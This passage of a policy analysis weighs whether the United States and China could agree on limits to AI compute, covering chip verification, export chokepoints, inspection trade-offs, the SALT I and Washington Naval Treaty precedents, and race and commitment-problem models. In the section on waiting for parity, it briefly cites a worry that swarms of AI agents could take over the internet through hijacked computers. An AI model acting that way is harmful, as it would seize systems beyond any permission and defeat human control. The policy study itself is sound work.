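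Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agreement to fail because of this problem before any other. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is conspicuous. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centers found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100e fit inside a 12-meter container. Sites with Huawei's chips are somewhat easier to find because the chips use more power for the same amount of computing. At Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, a site reaches 10 megawatts with about 4,800 H100e.

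Supporters of an early agreement can reply that waiting makes this problem worse. In the projections above, China's stock grows at least fourfold between 2026 and 2030, and the newer Chinese chips will lack the sales records outside China that most of the foreign chips have. An early agreement that stopped unmonitored production would also leave any hidden chips to become obsolete.

A higher limit on training runs would also make violations harder to hide. Four of the eight proposals set a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A violator would need about 32,000 H100e to reach 10²⁷ operations in a year, which is hard to hide in one place. But the violator could spread the work over many small sites, and a higher limit would allow more dangerous training.

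Better algorithms are a more urgent reason to agree early. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100e in 2027 would need about 40 in 2032, and inspectors would be looking for hardware that fills part of a shipping container instead of a large building. This would happen even if China never built a lithography machine. It would also undermine an agreement signed in 2027 unless the agreement slowed research, which is why the MIRI draft restricts work on more efficient training.

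Koopmanschap and Barten add that secret factories would become more feasible as the computing power needed for dangerous AI fell, because simpler chips would be enough. The factories would still be easier to find than the data centers that used those chips.

### Chokepoints that other countries hold

Most of the chokepoints are in other countries. Counting chips at TSMC requires Taiwan's cooperation, tracking HBM requires South Korea's, and withholding machines or servicing requires the Netherlands and Japan to agree or yield to American pressure. If the Dutch let ASML keep servicing Chinese factories, the threat to cut off servicing would fail, though inspectors could still count chips in Taiwan.

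These governments have their own interests. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) described Japan as reluctant to adopt the full American controls, partly because it feared Beijing's power over critical minerals. The Dutch government is lobbying against the MATCH Act. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* concludes that Beijing's licensing of rare earths and other minerals has turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage.

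Allies might support an agreement more readily than American export controls. The controls reduce their companies' sales to China, while an agreement could let members buy and sell chips under supervision. This could appeal to South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make memory and other chips. It offers less to the Netherlands, because the MIRI draft would let the United States keep blocking sales of ASML's machines to China.

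Taiwan is the hardest case. China would want to know how many chips TSMC was making for American companies, but Taiwan would be unlikely to admit inspectors from a government that claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could count chips at TSMC on terms similar to those Taiwan accepts for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect those facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States.

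### Inspecting Chinese factories

Chinese factories would still be hard to hide after China became self-sufficient, because plants that make advanced chips are large, expensive and few, wherever their machines come from. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory is infeasible because of its size and complexity, neither of which would change if China replaced ASML. If Beijing agreed, inspectors could count chips at SMIC in 2032 much as they could at TSMC. This seriously challenges the claim that nothing could replace the chokepoints.

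Beijing might not agree, though. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but what they see may also help its rival to attack or outcompete it. If inspections thorough enough to verify a deal reveal too much to be safe, the two sides will not make the deal, even if both would benefit. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War, the arms races between the world wars and the attempts to disarm Iraq after 1991.

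Chip factories fit this account well. To rule out hidden production, an inspector might need to know how many wafers a factory processes, how many of the chips work, which machines it uses and how many spare parts it has. American officials could use the same information to decide which part or machine to withhold next. Data center inspections carry similar risks for both countries, since inspectors might see military work or a company's training methods.

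A supporter of the closing-window argument can reply that the trade-off is a reason to agree soon. Western governments can learn something about Chinese production from ASML's records without anyone entering a factory, so China can reveal less and still satisfy them. Once those records stop being useful, inspectors would have to see more.

Less intrusive inspections would also help. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside former missile plants, where they could weigh vehicles that came out and x-ray some of them. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for monitoring chip factories, but concede that it is harder to tell from the outside what a chip can do. They would let sensitive data centers use more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who need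 to see secret code could live on site, with limits on their contact with home, until the secrets were out of date. They also suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still run models but could not easily be used in a large training run. Inspectors could check these restrictions without seeing any code.

But the trade-off also gives China a reason to wait. While its factories need foreign machines and parts, disclosing how they work would show Washington where to apply pressure. Once China is self-sufficient, the same information would be much less useful to American export-control officials, although it could still help someone planning sabotage or an attack. Beijing might therefore be more willing to open its factories in 2032 than in 2027.

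Washington could make early inspections safer for China by promising not to base new export controls on what inspectors learned. China would have little reason to believe that promise unless Washington also gave up some of its power to impose controls. The more the United States uses chokepoints to put pressure on China, the more reason China has to hide the factories that inspectors would need to see.

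## The case that parity makes agreement easier

China would have less reason to hide its factories from inspectors once Western governments had nothing left to withhold. Supporters of the parity argument can use this point, because a state with its own supply need not fear that an agreement is meant to control it. They also claim that a trailing government will refuse to make its inferiority permanent and that one far ahead sees little reason to limit itself. They can add that equal ceilings are simple to write and easy to defend at home, because neither government has to explain why it accepted less than the other.

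By the estimates used earlier, the United States will have about 37 million H100e at the end of 2026 and China about 4 million. A freeze would leave the United States with about nine times as much computing power as China. A shared ceiling of 10 million would let China more than double its stock while American companies switched off 27 million H100e. Near parity, a freeze and a shared ceiling would have almost the same effect, and neither side would have to give up much.

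### The argument in the debate over AI

Writers on AI have mostly used these claims one at a time, as several did after September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea because the United States was ahead of China and, in his view, had to stay ahead. A leading government would be expected to respond this way if the parity argument is right.

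Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and preserve American dominance. That fits the claims about permanent inferiority and coercion. But by objecting to unequal terms, the newspaper was not promising to accept equal ones.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The model includes the gap in capability between the players, and in one outcome the leader pauses while the trailing side races to catch up. The trailing side stops racing only when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not stop it. In this model, then, a gap can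 get in the way of a mutual pause, but the remedy is greater fear of the technology rather than parity.

### Missiles in the 1960s

The main precedent for the parity argument is SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which ended in 1972. The two governments limited launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and for submarine missiles. The yearly figures below come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*, and the last column is the American total divided by the Soviet total.

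| End of year | US ICBMs | US submarine missiles | Soviet ICBMs | Soviet submarine missiles | US–Soviet ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 12 | 32 | 4 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 1962 | 203 | 144 | 30 | 72 | 3.4 |
| 1963 | 597 | 160 | 80 | 72 | 5.0 |
| 1964 | 907 | 320 | 180 | 72 | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 560 | 333 | 78 | 3.8 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 656 | 701 | 87 | 2.2 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 656 | 909 | 138 | 1.6 |
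| 1969 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,053 | 221 | 1.3 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,361 | 317 | 1.0 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,547 | 503 | 0.8 |
| SALT I limits | 1,054 | 656 | 1,618 | 740 | 0.7 |

In January 1964, when the United States had about five times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, it proposed a verified freeze on both sides' strategic weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. No agreement followed, and Washington proposed talks in December 1966. Garthoff writes in *SALT Treaties* that Moscow equivocated until May 1968, when it had numerical parity in sight. The talks opened in November 1969, and by the time President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the accords in May 1972, the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States.

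The timing supports the claim that a trailing state holds out. The United States made its offers while it led by a wide margin, which counts against the claim that a leader far ahead has no interest in limits. But a freeze would have preserved that lead, so the offers are weak evidence of whether a leader will accept equality.

Moscow also agreed to talk before it had caught up. In May 1968 the United States still had roughly twice as many missiles, but the ratio had been falling for four years. The expectation of parity may have been what mattered. If so, China's position in the late 2020s is closer to the Soviet Union's in the early 1960s than in 1968, because all three projections above show China falling further behind until 2028.

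The Soviet Union caught up partly because the United States stopped adding missiles. The American total stayed at 1,710 from 1967 until the treaty, while the Soviet Union added about 200 ICBMs a year during the talks. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another hundred missiles. American AI companies, by contrast, have not behaved as if any amount of computing power were enough. Unless they pause, China would have to add computing power far faster than projected to reach parity.

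The precedent also helps distinguish parity from self-sufficiency. The Soviet Union built its own missiles throughout the 1960s, and Washington could not stop it by withholding parts, but Moscow still put off talks until the gap was closing. If Beijing reasons the same way, Chinese self-sufficiency will not be enough to bring it to an agreement.

### What else made SALT I possible

Satellites made it possible to verify both accords without either country having to admit inspectors. The accords relied on "national technical means," chiefly observation satellites, and both countries promised not to interfere with them or conceal weapons from them. FAS describes intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

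The Partial Test Ban Treaty suggests that being able to verify compliance can matter more than parity. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in August 1963, when the United States had three to five times as many missiles. According to The New Indian Express, the treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which they could not. It did not limit the number of weapons, so the Soviet Union could sign and keep building. An agreement to limit activities such as testing may therefore not require parity, even if an agreement to limit stocks does.

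Alongside the limits on missiles, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses against missiles. Garthoff thinks cost also made agreement easier, because both sides doubted that the available defenses were worth the money. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, and mothballed it in 1975 as too expensive.

Politics mostly affected the timing. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 stopped talks that were about to begin, and the new Nixon administration reviewed its policies before starting them. The two governments' leaders intervened in 1971 to end a later deadlock over whether an agreement should cover offensive missiles or only defenses.

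Parity therefore explains why Moscow became willing to discuss missile numbers in 1968 better than it explains what the two sides signed in 1972. Satellites alone don't explain Moscow's change, since the United States was already estimating the number of Soviet launchers in 1963. But without satellites, each side would have had to guess whether the other was complying, even with equal forces.

### Equal ceilings and what to count

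SALT I set unequal limits on missile launchers. It froze those that existed or were under construction, at 2,358 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. According to NTI, each country could add submarine launchers, up to 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States, but only by retiring the same number of older launchers.

Washington could accept the lower number because it was ahead in weapons that the agreement left out. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the deal limited neither bombers nor warheads. By Norris and Cochran's count, the United States had 7,873 strategic warheads and bombs at the end of 1972, about three times the Soviet Union's 2,573.

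Unequal limits were politically awkward in the United States. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* of May 1972 prepared readers for critics who would say the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority." Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on equal totals of 2,400 missiles and bombers, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 kept that principle. Equal ceilings made the treaty easier to defend, but the United States never ratified it because relations collapsed after the Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan.

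The two sides also argued about what to count. Soviet negotiators wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other country's territory. This would have covered American bombers in Europe but not Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. Compute negotiators could similarly dispute whose total should include the American-owned chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Measuring in megawatts would overstate the computing power of China's less efficient chips, so the two countries could reach parity on that measure years before they did in H100e.

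Even with an agreed measure, the United States and China might not know when they had reached parity. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* gives 105 to 120 operational Soviet ICBM launchers for October 1963, while Norris and Cochran give 80 for the end of that year. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American analysts later underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had overestimated them in the previous decade. Estimates of China's compute stock in 2026 differ by a similar factor or more.

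### China's position on nuclear reductions

China has made a version of the parity argument about its own nuclear weapons. It has long said that the United States and Russia must cut their much larger arsenals before it joins arms control talks. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that China would happily join three-way talks if the United States was ready to come down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. The American arsenal was then nearly 20 times as large as China's.

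His last remark makes the position hard to interpret. China may sincerely object to limits that would lock in its inferiority, or it may be naming a condition that it knows the other side will refuse, so that it can keep building without appearing to reject arms control. Its response to limits near parity would show which is true, but it has never faced that choice.

Applied to AI chips, the same condition would require American companies to give up most of their computing power before China accepted any limit on its own. The Soviet position in 1968 was also different, because the Soviet Union closed the gap by building up its arsenal instead of waiting for the United States to reduce its own.

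### Close races and risk

Parity could be dangerous if no agreement followed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

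A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will stay behind as long as:

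s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader can therefore adopt a safety level equal to the gap divided by enmity, up to 1. If enmity is 0.8, a gap of 0.6 gives a 25% chance of disaster and a gap of 0.2 gives a 75% chance. When the gap is zero, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain. By this reasoning, the years around parity would be the most dangerous part of the race.

This link between gap and risk disappears if the teams know less. When each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety by that alone. When it does not know even that, every team chooses the same level. For two teams with enmity of 1, and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

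| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk rises when rivals know more about each other's capabilities. Counting chips through inspections would give the US and China more of this information, so an agreement that revealed chip stocks without limiting the race could increase the risk.

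The model assumes that one team wins everything, that the teams' capabilities never change, that all of them feel the same enmity, and that any increase in safety reduces speed. It also leaves out computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, despite a US-to-China compute stock ratio of around 9. If that is a small gap, the two countries may already be in the kind of close race that is dangerous in the model, and keeping China's compute stock small has not prevented it.

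The model can also support the parity argument, because its equations imply that close rivals gain the most from an agreement. With enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, as before, the leader can expect a value of 0.25 and the runner-up 0.05 without an agreement. An enforceable agreement on complete safety would raise these to 1 and 0.2. If the gap is 0.8 instead, the leader is already completely safe, and an agreement would add nothing for either side.

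### Using a lead to slow down

A country far enough ahead could slow down without its rival's consent and still keep first place. This argument favors a high stock ratio, so it conflicts with the parity argument.

Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes that an extra year or two before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, if researchers used the time to make models safer. He thinks developers could gain this time through coordinated pacing without giving up the American lead. He wants evaluators inside the companies first, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, though not necessarily in that strict order.

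According to Kumari, Amodei acknowledges that the democracies' lead limits how long they can slow down on their own. He also supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his plan, these restrictions lengthen the lead and allow more time for safety work.

A lead of six or seven months is shorter than the year or two he wants. If the United States stopped and China continued at its present pace, China would catch up in about half a year. ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down too, because its developers learn so much from American models and methods. It estimates that without that help, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it,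 so the gap might hardly change. But holding models back would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies.

Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would slow that growth but also reduce the American lead. ChinaTalk expects the loss to be smaller than it sounds, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If American companies gave up half their computing power at the end of 2026, the United States would still have more than four times as much as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would reduce it by perhaps 1% to 2%.

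The main disagreement is over how much time safety work needs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

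A growing US lead may also change how China behaves. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how Beijing would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If Chinese leaders expected to lose everything, they might spend more on AI, take more risks or consider sabotage. In the race model, greater enmity has the same effect on risk as a smaller gap, so a policy that doubled both the gap and the enmity would leave the leader no safer.

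### If parity comes after 2030

Parity is unlikely before the 2030s. If governments wait for it, they will have no mutual limits on compute during the years when the most dangerous systems may appear. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. On the projections above, the United States would have 11 to 15 times as much computing power as China at the end of 2027. If the danger came three years later than he fears, it would still arrive before the end of 2030. Someone who expects such systems in the 2040s would lose much less by waiting.

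SALT I shows how a delay can do harm. The talks lost a year after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and during that year the United States successfully tested missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets. Garthoff calls this a significant harm of the delay, because the negotiators then placed no restrictions on such missiles. The number of American strategic warheads and bombs rose from 7,873 in 1972 to 10,810 in 1977, while the number of launchers stayed within the agreed limits. In AI, better algorithms could similarly make a ceiling on chips obsolete.

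A supporter of the parity argument can answer warnings about delay by saying that if China would refuse any limit on its stock of computing power while it trails, governments give up no deal by waiting. This answer depends on the claim that trailing states refuse such limits, and it does not apply to every kind of limit.

### Equal limits on unequal stocks

Governments could set equal limits on training runs or data centers long before the two countries had equal stocks of computing power. The ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, with 100 launchers per site, and later only one site each, although their missile forces were quite different. Garthoff regards the treaty as a significant achievement and the freeze on offensive missiles as much less important. The two governments found it easiest to agree on equal limits for weapons that neither had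 built in large numbers.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no training run could use more than 10²⁷ operations, or about a year's work for 32,000 H100e. Each country already has far more chips than this, so the ceiling would restrict both. In the case where China has only its own memory, the 2030 stocks would allow the following:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stock, end of 2030 | 288 million H100e | 17 million H100e |
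| Largest training run allowed | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| Year-long runs of that size it could do at once | About 9,000 | About 530 |

China would not have to accept a smaller limit, but it would still be far behind. American companies could run 17 times as many experiments and serve 17 times as many users or AI agents. If national power came to depend more on running models than on training the largest ones, China might still regard such an agreement as unequal.

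Washington might object for the opposite reason, that the leading country would sacrifice more, because a ceiling on the size of training runs would take away one of the main advantages of having more chips. Similarly, a cap of 100,000 H100e per data center would force the owner of Colossus 2 to divide its 1.2 million H100e among at least 12 sites, while Huawei's 81,000 at Horinger could stay where they were. An American president would need to fear the technology itself, and not only China, to accept either cap. Amodei's position suggests that this is possible for the head of a leading AI company, but Trump's response suggests it is harder for a government.

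Amodei also favors a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists this as one of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. According to The New Indian Express, he offers SALT as a model for such a limit, which would not require equal compute stocks. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missile launchers, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering ordinary questions. An equal limit on training runs has the same weakness. The United States and China could agree to one before reaching parity, but to verify it they would need much more access to each other's computers than the United States and the Soviet Union needed to each other's missiles.

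## Whether an early agreement could be reached and would last

Even if inspectors could verify an agreement, either government might abandon it once it expected to get better terms. A compute agreement signed in 2027 would have to last through the years in which China learns to do without foreign memory chips, and perhaps without foreign lithography machines. Political scientists have a general explanation for why agreements break down when power shifts like this, and it suggests which terms might hold.

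### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain would spare both of them the losses of war. One of his answers is that a rising state can promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but no court can enforce that promise. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Robert Powell generalized the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that bargaining fails when power shifts so far and so fast that nothing the rising state can offer today makes up for what its rival will lose later.

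The same logic applies to contests short of war. Suppose AI brings a benefit worth 100 in each of two periods, and the United States and China divide it according to their power. Without a treaty, the United States would get 90 and China 10 in the first period, and the split would be 70 to 30 in the second. Now suppose they sign a treaty that fixes the split at 90 to 10 for both periods.

When the second period arrives, China gets 10 if it keeps the treaty. If it breaks the treaty and bargains again, it gets 30 minus whatever breaking the treaty costs it. It therefore keeps the treaty only if:

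10 ≥ 30 − cost of breaking, or cost of breaking ≥ 20

If China would lose only 5 by breaking the treaty, a treaty with fixed terms would fail. A treaty that raised China's share to 25 in the second period would last, because China could do no better by leaving. The United States would get 90 in the first period and 75 in the second, which is less than it would get if the fixed terms held but more than the 70 it would get after a collapse.

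American leaders can foresee this, which may put them off signing. Suppose that very strict export controls would keep the split at 90 to 10 in the second period but cost the United States 15 in lost sales and Chinese retaliation. The United States would then get 90 + 90 − 15 = 165 over the two periods, compared with 160 if it let China rise. China could give the United States the same 165 by giving up 5 of its 10 today, and would be glad to, since it would end up with 35 in total instead of 20.

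Now suppose the split in the second period would be 50 to 50. The United States would get 140 if it let China rise and 165 if it imposed the controls, so China would have to offer it 25 today, but China has only 10 to give. The United States therefore imposes the controls and wastes 15, even though both countries would be better off with a bargain that China could be trusted to keep. This is an example of what Powell calls a large, fast shift, so forecasts for Chinese chipmaking matter to a negotiator in Washington even if nothing has changed yet.

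### If China stays behind but stops depending on others

The example treats power as a single number, but China's position depends on both the stock ratio and its need for foreign supplies. Part of the reason China gets only 10 in the first period is that Washington can withhold memory and machines. Suppose that without this threat, but with the same stock ratio, China could get 15. The second period could then look like either of these:

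| | First period | Second period, China nearly caught up | Second period, China independent but still far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share if it bargained again | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| China's share under the fixed treaty | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from breaking the treaty, before costs | 0 | 20 | 5 |

A China that is independent of foreign supplies but far behind has much less to gain by breaking the treaty. However, losing those supplies would no longer hurt it, so deterring it would require another penalty of at least 5.

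Once the chokepoints have gone, the most obvious deterrent to China breaking a treaty is the threat of a new race. In the projection where China has only its own memory, the United States adds 72 million H100e in 2030 and China adds about 6 million. If China then broke a treaty, American companies could build 11 times as fast as Chinese ones. With the optimistic memory ramp, they could build less than three times as fast, and the threat would be much weaker. A wide gap in production can therefore sustain a treaty, but only if the United States can restart production quickly. That would be harder if a long freeze had led TSMC to switch its factories to other chips.

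The same projection reverses the roles, because without an agreement the ratio nearly doubles by the end of 2030. By that measure, the United States is the rising state, and Chinese leaders would have to worry that a later American president would find the limits too tight and leave. One precedent is President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after he gave the required six months' notice.

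Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped advancing AI without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore relies on the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else. They would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions if that failed.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

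The best-known test of an unequal limit is the treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in February 1922. It capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%. Its planners believed that 70%, but not 60%, would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams during the conference, so the American delegation knew that Japan would settle for 60% if pressed.

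Japan had three reasons to accept less than it wanted. Its navy already took about a third of the government's budget. The United States had begun a large shipbuilding program in 1916, and Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, judged that his country could not win a race against a much larger economy. Without a treaty, Japan might well have ended up with less than 60% of the American fleet. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet would therefore have had to fight far from a major base, which strengthened Japan's smaller navy in its own waters.

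The parties mostly kept to the limits on capital ships. They scrapped old ships and abandoned unfinished ones. This did not require inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. Compliance was worse where violations were harder to see. Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than the 10,000 tons that the treaty allowed. The treaty also set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the parties competed to build them until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped those as well.

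At London, Japan got about 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. These terms were better than those of 1922, but they still provoked fury in Japan. Officers on the naval staff accused the government of usurping the emperor's command of the navy, and a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that November. Over the next few years, opponents of the treaties forced many supporters out of the navy. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits, and the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December Japan gave formal notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

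Japan's departure from the naval treaties only partly fits the commitment problem. Japan did ask for better terms after more than a decade of growth, and its rivals would not concede enough to keep it in. But it could not win the naval race that followed. Its economy was still far smaller than America's, and in 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the US Navy. Japan also had a reason to leave that was unrelated to its own rise. The United States had let its fleet fall well below the treaty limits, and in March 1934 Congress authorized construction up to them, so Japan's actual position relative to the US fleet was about to get worse even though the legal ratio stayed the same.

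In the worked example, a treaty lasts if the rising state would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Japan's experience suggests that this is not enough, because leaders can misjudge the losses or care more about status than about the number of ships.

The treaty is still evidence against the claim that a weaker state will never accept an unequal limit. Japan accepted one because it expected to do worse in a race, and Chinese leaders could reason the same way. If they believed the slowest projection, they would expect a race to end with a US lead of 17 to 1 in 2030, so a freeze at the present 9 to 1 would leave them closer to the United States. A freeze would be less attractive if they believed the optimistic memory ramp, which ends at 7 to 1. Chris McGuire, whose estimates for the Council on Foreign Relations put Huawei far behind Nvidia, thinks China is close enough in AI to believe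 it can catch up and that this complicates any talks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If Beijing accepted his estimates, it would have a good reason to sign.

The Washington Naval Treaty lasted 13 years after it came into force in 1923, even though the United States could not stop Japan from building ships by withholding parts. That counts against the idea that an agreement must rest on chokepoints. But the treaty's 5:3 ratio between the American and Japanese fleets turned much of Japan's navy against it, and a freeze on AI chips would lock in a US–China ratio closer to 5:0.6.

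### Terms that could survive a shift in power

Negotiators could write the expected shift into the agreement. For instance, the American stock might stay at 37 million H100e while China's ceiling rose by 2 million a year, from 4 million at the end of 2027 to 20 million at the end of 2035. The US–China ratio would then fall from about 9 to just under 2. China would have less to gain from leaving because its share would keep rising under the treaty.

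Nobody knows what schedule to write. The projections above put the 2030 ratio anywhere from 7 to 17, and changing a single assumption can move it outside that range. If Chinese factories improved faster than the schedule allowed, China would be tempted to leave. If they improved more slowly, Washington would see itself as conceding an equality that China could not have achieved alone. The American concessions would also come last. China would have to accept limits in 2027 in return for a promise about 2035 from a US government that might have changed hands twice by then, so the commitment problem would reappear on the American side.

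If an agreement has a review clause, the parties do not need to forecast how conditions will change. The Washington Naval Treaty required a conference after eight years to consider technical developments, and any party could ask for one earlier if its security situation had changed. Scher and colleagues propose letting the parties change the limits on training runs after the agreement takes effect, and requiring the consent of only a few governments so that the limits can change quickly.

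The right to a review does not guarantee better terms. If a two-member council decides by consensus, the side that likes the existing terms can refuse to change them. The other side can then only threaten to leave, and the review sets a date for doing so. The naval powers met again in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out the following month when it did not get parity.

An agreement could limit what chips may do, for example by setting an equal ceiling on training runs. It would then not need to set a ratio of US to Chinese computing power, so neither country would have to renegotiate if China built more chip factories. Scher and colleagues propose first checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant controls on the chips.

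Under an agreement that limits training runs but not chip stocks, a country could break out quickly. Each government would hold a growing amount of computing power that only the rules kept out of a forbidden training run. A million H100e, fewer than Colossus 2 has today, could pass 10²⁷ operations in about 12 days. A country that expelled the inspectors might finish its run before the others had agreed on a response. A limit on ownership gives more warning, because a violator has to make the chips first.

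Under the remaining design, China could buy chips, memory or machines for as long as inspectors confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. In the example, a fixed treaty would hold if those supplies were worth at least 20 to China in the second period. Washington could cut off the supplies if China cheated, an option it would not have after a one-time concession.

But their value would fall as Chinese production improved, and both governments know it. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs will only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. A supply that Washington could cut off at any time would give them much the same motive. Beijing has already held back most of the Nvidia H200s that Washington was willing to license. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the small number of orders to China's effort to build its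 own chips, which he said was probably many years behind (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). President Trump seems to see the trade-off too. He said on 20 November that he would accept selling China no chips, but "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

Conditional supply would probably last longer if both countries used it. China could tie its exports of critical minerals to American compliance, so that each country would lose something by cheating. China has already shown that it is willing to withhold these minerals. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that Beijing had only suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire in late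 November. But each country would also be working to end its own dependence, and a cutoff can provoke the country it is meant to restrain. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan went to war within five months.

These designs could be combined. Equal limits on training runs would avoid the argument over ratios, and a loose cap on compute stocks would slow a breakout. The two governments would still have to agree on the cap, and they have not begun negotiating one.

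### What the two governments discussed in 2026

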